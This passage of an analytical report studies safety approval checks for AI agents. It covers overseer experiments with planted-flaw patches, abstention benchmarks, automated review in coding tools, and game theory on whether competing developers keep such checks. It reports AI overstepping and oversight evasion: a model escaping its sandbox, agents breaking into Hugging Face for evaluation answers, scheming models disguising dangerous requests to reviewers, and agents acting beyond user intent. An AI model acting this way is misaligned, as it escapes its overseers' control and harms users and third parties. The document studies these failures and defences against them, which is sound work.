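| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No constraint | 55.0% | 29.0% |

With a 5% target, the agent solved about half as many tasks as it did without a constraint. Part of this large drop came from the experiment's design. The fallback was the attempt with the least effort, so being careful automatically meant doing less work. A company would lose less if its fallback were a competent engineer or a thorough patch from a more trusted model. The low turn limits also kept every figure below what developers usually report, since developers often allow 25 to 100 turns or more.

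The "solved" column also includes flawed patches that passed the project's tests. If flawed and clean patches passed equally often, patches with a planted flaw account for about 16 of the unconstrained agent's 29 percentage points, and removing all flawed patches leaves every row in the table between 12% and 14%. The unconstrained agent's lead would then consist almost entirely of flawed work, though its owner might not discover this for years.

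The overseers' judgement contributed surprisingly little. A system that ignored the overseers and used the most thorough patch on a random one in 11 tasks and the fallback on the rest would have had a violation rate of 5% and solved about 13.5% of the tasks. Using the overseers' scores raised the share solved to 14.3%, which is two or three more tasks out of 300.

A perfect reviewer would have done much better by approving the most thorough patch in the 45% of tasks where that patch was clean and using the middle patch in the rest. If clean patches passed as often as flawed ones, and the middle patches did at least as well as the quickest, this would have solved at least about 20% of the tasks with no violations. Imperfect checking would then account for at least a third of the gap between the 5% target and the unconstrained agent.

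In an earlier version of the experiment, 30% of the best-rated patches had planted flaws, and every task had two clean alternatives besides the fallback. With a 5% target, the system still took the fallback in 66.5% of tasks, and 6.3% of the patches it used were flawed. Planted flaws can account for at most about 23 percentage points of those fallbacks, so in more than 40% of all tasks the system gave up a useful patch when none of the candidates had a planted flaw. With a 20% target, it took the fallback in only 21.1% of tasks but blocked only a third of the flaws.

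Overman and Bayati also tested a distribution shift by raising the share of tasks with a planted flaw from 20% to 80% after 100 tasks, then lowering it again after another 100. With a 5% target, the violation rate was 6.7% in the first phase, 6.1% in the second and 3.8% in the third. A rival method, in which overseers vote and the system keeps adjusting the score needed for a vote in favour, reached 18.2% in the second phase. The penalty adapted quickly because the system found out immediately whether each patch it had used was flawed.

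### Two games with different prices

The second set of tests used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action would be, and five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The fallback was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The loss counted only violations beyond the fallback's, so the agent took no penalty for violations it couldn't avoid.

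| Rule | Reward, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Violations | Reward, *Pendragon Rising* | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the fallback | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 | 0.0% |
| 5% target | 39.5 | 6.2% | 316.2 | 6.1% |
| 10% target | 49.0 | 10.9% | 332.2 | 8.2% |
| 15% target | 55.5 | 12.7% | 343.3 | 12.0% |
| No constraint | 54.0 | 21.5% | 435.0 | 30.0% |

In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent with a 15% target earned slightly more reward than the unconstrained agent and committed about 40% fewer violations. The difference in reward is probably chance, since rewards varied by about seven points between the ten runs. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced the reward by about a fifth, and a 10% target reduced it by about a quarter.

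Overman and Bayati suggest that ethical play in the first game often coincides with high reward. The difference between the games fits the earlier point that refusing the most valuable actions reduces performance far more than refusing ordinary ones. Two games are too few to show which pattern is more common, and neither has a rival player who could take what the careful agent gives up.

Adjusting the level of caution can also reduce the performance lost to it. In a simulated landscape where the risk of harming wildlife rose and fell with the seasons, an agent with a fixed penalty scored 62 and caused harm on 22.5% of its steps. With an adjustable penalty, it scored 70 at almost the same rate of harm, 22.9%. The fixed penalty made the agent wait too long in winter, when there was little to harm.

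### Violations that nobody reports

The method depends on someone finding out about violations. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the reports matter less over time. But if the reports consistently understate violations by up to five percentage points, the true rate can stay five points above the target. A reporting delay of $D$ steps adds $D/n$ to the bound. For 300 patches and a delay of 300 steps, that adds 100 percentage points, so the bound no longer limits the violation rate. Delays can be long, as with the Heartbleed flaw, which stayed in use for two years before anyone reported it.

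Overman and Bayati acknowledge that reliable reports are often scarce. They also point out that planting flaws can't show how often an agent would produce them by itself, and that a safe fallback can be hard to specify. Their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes because it controls a long-run average. A 1% target allows one violation in 100 actions whether that violation exposes a password or starts a war, and the penalty rises only after the violation.

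### Do models know when to stop?

If AI agents reliably declined the right tasks on their own, an approval test would have less to block. Researchers first studied this ability with questions that have no good answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on weight and the owner hasn't said what the dog weighs.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets that they should decline to answer, along with ordinary questions that they should answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is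 to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally recognise an unsolvable problem and still fail to abstain.

In AbstentionBench, telling models when they shouldn't answer improved abstention without causing many more unnecessary refusals. This suggests that models can be somewhat more cautious without becoming much less useful. However, the models were from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, and the benchmark tested conversations, where the worst result is a wrong answer.

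*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that can act, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one version of each task the agent should go ahead, and in the other a single change means it should stop or ask. For instance, a user might ask for a briefing on an approved policy when two records disagree about which year's version was approved. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets half of the tasks right, but never both tasks in a pair.

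On average, the 17 models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and correctly abstained from 59.1% of those they should not have. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4% but was much more cautious.

| Model | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
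| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |

Opus 4.7 completed 14 percentage points fewer of the legitimate tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro and stopped correctly 14 points more often. The models differ in many other ways, so the gap in completed work can't all be attributed to caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also far better at abstaining than Gemini 3 Flash while completing almost as many tasks, so better judgement can sometimes make a model more cautious with little loss of completed work.

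The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of tasks with actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. In some cases an agent cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. When the reason to stop emerged only during the task, agents that failed to abstain had already seen that reason 74% of the time. This is a good reason to use a separate check to decide whether an agent should proceed, as the approval test does.

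### Automatic approval in coding tools

Developers of coding agents have already replaced some user approval with automated review on a large scale. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. Users accepted 93% of the requests, and many stopped reading them carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic replacement in which fixed rules allow routine actions, such as reading files, and a second AI model reviews the rest. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

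The review has a quick first stage that tends to block actions and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one blocked. Anthropic measured false refusals on 10,000 actions from its employees' work. It measured missed dangers on 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Real excessive actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
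|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage cut false refusals by about 95% but also let through more than twice as many dangerous actions. With only 52 real examples, the true miss rate for both stages could easily be between about 9% and 30%.

If errors were independent, a job of 100 actions would have about a 33% chance of at least one false refusal with both stages, and would almost certainly have one with the first stage alone. But a false refusal rarely ends the job, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. Anthropic says this usually takes a single retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, a person takes over.

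OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where the agent can work without asking for permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's internal use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of excessive action.

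Stopping three times in 10,000 actions is a very small loss. The sandbox makes this possible by limiting what most actions can affect, so nobody has to ask about their consequences. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the review doesn't protect against a scheming model, which could make a dangerous request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

Asking a person to approve an AI's commands is slower than using an automatic check and may not be safer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests refused it only about 5% of the time. The environment was artificial and mistakes had no consequences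 for the testers, so people protecting their own code might do better.

According to Anthropic, business users of the automatic mode submit about 25% more code changes. Some of that difference may be because busier programmers choose the mode. Even if the mode causes all of it, the figure reflects the work people save by not approving actions themselves, and doesn't measure how much the automatic check reduces output compared with no check.

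Developers measured these error rates on their own products, and the results depend heavily on the test cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Claude Code's check with artificial attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which the check missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. That figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it suggests that low error rates on routine work may not carry over to harder decisions.

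A weak check can also lose its benefit when wrongly accepting an action is much worse than wrongly rejecting one. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) considers AI reviewers that decide whether to accept AI-written patches. If accepting a patch that fails its tests is ten times as bad as rejecting one that passes, the reviewer should reject any patch with more than about a 9.1% chance of failing. A blog's summary of the paper reports that a system combining a reviewer with a separate monitor accepted 58–68% of patches when the two errors were equally bad. At ten to one, every version rejected every patch because the check wasn't informative enough to make any of them worth the risk.

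### Scoring an action and asking about its consequences

The overseers in Overman and Bayati's experiments scored actions without questioning a model about what it predicted the actions would do. A reviewer who had seen four files from a large project had to guess whether a patch looked suspicious, even though the agent that wrote the patch had been told to include a flaw. Under the approval test, overseers would ask, "Will this patch let a stranger read private data?", and a truthful reporter would answer from what the agent knew. Overseers would then probably catch most of the planted flaws and approve more of the clean patches. If developers can build such a reporter, the experiments may overstate the competitiveness cost in this respect.

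The approval test is stricter than Overman and Bayati's method in other ways. It rejects any action that gets a "no", however useful, while their method lets a sufficiently useful action outweigh the penalty. Their method also loosens its restrictions after a run of harmless actions, while the approval test keeps the same threshold. A 5% target would be far too lax for most of the harms the approval test is supposed to prevent, and even with the 1% target, their method solved only one percentage point more tasks than always taking the fallback.

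Claude Code's automatic check is somewhat closer to the approval test, because its instructions tell the reviewing model to judge an action by its real effects. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may or may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history. The check could probably answer a narrow question, such as whether the action will erase other people's work. But whether a vague request authorised the action may have no clear answer, and refusing every unclear case would bring back many of the interruptions that the automatic mode was meant to remove.

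## Would competitors accept the cost?

A developer might accept the cost of the approval test if its rivals did too, but refuse to bear it alone. Whether competing developers adopt the test therefore depends partly on what each expects the others to do.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two equally able developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep the approval test. If only one drops it, that developer takes business worth 20 from the other. If both drop it, neither gains an edge. Each unrestricted system also has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs both developers 100, because customers turn against the whole industry. With two unrestricted systems, the chance of at least one accident is 19%, and a second accident adds no further loss. The average results are:

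| | B keeps the test | B drops the test |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the test | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −30, B: 10 |
| A drops the test | A: 10, B: −30 | A: −19, B: −19 |

If B keeps the test, A does better by dropping it (10 instead of 0). If B drops it, A still does better by dropping it (−19 instead of −30). B faces the same choice, so both drop the test and each loses 19, although neither would have lost anything if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. The table doesn't include the public's losses, so both developers would still drop the test even if the accident also made everyone else lose 1,000.

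Let $g$ be the business at stake, $p$ the chance that an unrestricted system causes the accident, and $L$ what the accident costs each developer. Dropping the test pays when

$$g>pL\ \text{ if the rival keeps it,}\qquad g>p(1-p)L\ \text{ if the rival drops it.}$$

The second threshold is lower because the rival may cause the accident anyway, so a developer prevents less by holding back. With $L=100$, the best choice depends on $g$ as follows.

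| Chance of an accident | Keep the test whatever the rival does | Do what the rival does | Drop the test whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $g$ below 9 | 9 to 10 | above 10 |
| 50% | below 25 | 25 to 50 | above 50 |
| 90% | below 9 | 9 to 90 | above 90 |

Lowering the cost of the test always helps persuade developers to keep it, but greater fear of an accident helps only up to a point. With 20 at stake, a developer drops the test if the chance of an accident is 10% and keeps it if the chance is 50%, whatever its rival does. At 90%, a developer that expects its rival to drop the test has little reason to keep it, because the accident will probably happen anyway.

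Developers may also disagree about the danger. Suppose the business at stake is worth 30, and developer A puts the chance of an accident at 50% for either system, while developer B puts it at 10%. B drops the test whatever A does. A would keep the test if B did, but drops it because B does, so the less worried developer's choice determines what both do.

### Trusting a rival and checking on it

When a developer's best choice is to do what its rival does, the outcome depends on how much each trusts the other. With a 50% chance of an accident and 40 at stake, A should keep the test only if it is at least 60% sure that B will. If the stake falls to 30, A needs to be only 20% sure. Research that reduces the competitive disadvantage of keeping the test can therefore make an agreement easier to reach, even if the disadvantage never gets close to zero.

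The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more detailed race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. It has four possible outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The last outcome can happen in the simple game if the two sides have different amounts to gain. With a 10% chance of an accident, a leader that would gain only 5 by dropping the test keeps it, while a laggard that would gain 20 drops it. According to the newspaper, the model implies that a laggard stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but that cutting its supply of chips doesn't stop it.

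Each developer can also agree to keep the test for as long as the other does. Suppose the figures in the first table apply every month for a year, and each developer drops the test as soon as it discovers that the other has. A developer that cheats by secretly dropping the test gains 10 a month until its rival finds out, then loses 19 a month. Over the year, it loses 199 if discovery takes one month but gains 4 if discovery takes eight. The agreement can also fail if a few months' lead is enough to win outright, or if both developers know when the contest will end, because nobody can punish cheating in the final month.

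Detecting a violation may be difficult. The New Indian Express points out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which, unlike atmospheric tests, other countries couldn't detect from a distance. A data centre training a new AI system looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes putting independent evaluators inside each AI company with the same kind of access as employees. They could check whether every action goes through the approval test, but they would also need to examine the questions and the threshold, because a developer that accepts 90% confidence could claim to use the same test as one that requires 99.9%. And if the reporter only predicts what people would believe, a developer could follow every rule and still approve dangerous actions without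 knowing it.

### Making the test cheap or making everyone pay

ARC wanted a method that sacrifices almost no competitiveness, because somebody may deploy the more dangerous system whatever everyone else does. In the game, this means making $g$ small enough that a developer keeps the test even if its rival doesn't, so neither has to trust or inspect the other.

The worry led ARC to reject some ideas that might have worked. One was to reward an AI for thinking in concepts that people can follow. ARC replied that the most accurate predictor might be incomprehensible, so a developer who insisted on familiar concepts could end up with a worse predictor and lose to a competitor who didn't. ARC granted that the proposal might work in practice if the loss were modest and developers coordinated to avoid the scarier kind of system, but it wasn't looking for a solution that depended on those conditions.

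ARC was more relaxed about spending extra on the reporter. If training the reporter costs 10% as much as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost raises the total training cost by only about 9%. That figure doesn't include the value of the actions that the test rules out. Developers also couldn't pay their way to a solution. When asked, ARC didn't know of a method that worked at every level of ability, even a very expensive one.

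The alternative is to let the test remain costly and require everybody to use it. In the first game, suppose a regulator catches 60% of developers that drop the test and fines each of them 20. The expected fine of 12 is enough to make both developers keep the test. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei's argument that regulating all the leading American companies is the most effective method because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate. OpenAI makes a similar case for shared standards in a November essay. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that these standards would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability, so that companies don't fall behind for being cautious.

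Rules can also protect the companies that ask for them. The American Conservative argues that established firms can bear the burden while new ones can't, which would leave the market to companies like Anthropic. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and questions whether the industry should police itself. A leading company's support for a general slowdown is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a restriction its rivals didn't share.

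National rules also don't bind foreign rivals. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. If both governments believe that the winner takes everything, $g$ is enormous, and only a very large expected harm or penalty could make restraint worthwhile.

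### What developers gave up in 2026

Anthropic's policy moved from an unconditional promise towards doing what its rivals do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

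Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, when the approval test would be hardest to keep. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) gives the same reasoning.

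The change may have made promises less useful. One participant in the discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3* insisted that Anthropic had presented the earlier commitment as unconditional and could have stated a condition if it had meant one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some critics now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. If rivals agree, a promise does little to assure them that the other side will keep the test.

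In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

OpenAI slowed down without waiting for an agreement. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, training of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, stopped for just over two weeks, and the company's largest planned training run reportedly stayed on hold for longer. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable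 models in September for safety and security work and later described this as having "a real competitive cost", but the article gives no figure. OpenAI also said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators whatever its rivals did, but he left limits on the pace of progress for companies and governments to coordinate. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace "even at a cost". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to host evaluators. The Indian Express reports that he said companies could start without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk's only public statement of support was "Dario is right".

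A developer gives up very little by agreeing with an essay. Just before the essay appeared, Altman discussed a coordinated pause with his staff, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought rivals might find it difficult to agree on one. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed later in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes it as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. A voluntary accord may make developers more confident in each other, but it doesn't penalise a developer that drops out.

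In November, Anthropic went further. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, and that Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and promised to wait 14 days before using one to improve future models, although Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days.

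It is hard to estimate how much the delay set Anthropic back overall. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also benefited from the delay by using it to fix more than 18,000 security issues. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that AI might be six generations from a critical level once it can improve itself, in which case six waits would add only 84 days.

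An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back more. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. It also notes that outsiders never saw the original date for the November training run, so they can't confirm that the run was delayed. But Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, which makes the claim more credible than if it had appeared only in a blog post. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though an index change that day also forced some funds to buy.

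These episodes show that leading developers will give up weeks or months while their rivals continue, but none of the developers restricted a system to actions that overseers could evaluate. A pause causes a single delay, whereas the approval test would keep blocking valuable actions for as long as the system ran. A company that can tolerate a six-week delay might therefore not accept a permanent 10% loss. However, a pause stops harmless work along with dangerous work, and a good approval test would let most of the harmless work continue.

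### When the unrestricted system is expensive too

An unrestricted system can also harm its owner, which would reduce the advantage of dropping the test. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to the evaluation, though nobody had asked them to. "Will this action break into another organisation's computers?" is a narrow question, and a truthful reporter could have stopped the attack if it had predicted the break-in. OpenAI might then have avoided some of the disruption that followed.

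Losses that fall only on the owner work like a fine. In the first game, an expected private loss of 12 from running without the test would make both developers keep it. Losses shared with rivals deter much less, as when one company's accident turns customers against all AI companies, including the careful ones. Amodei reports incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, but less severe, across the industry, including at Anthropic. He urges every company to act as though the attack had been its own.

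A reputation for care can also bring benefits. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that rivals became more interested in a practice after a few candidates cited it when turning them down. He reports similar effects among customers. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think will help them fit in. He also objects that a company that leads in order to set an example encourages others to race, and that even the best current practices are inadequate.

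OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost many customers over the Hugging Face attack. Amodei says the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Siddiqui reports that in September, about two months after the attack, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power for existing users of its latest model.
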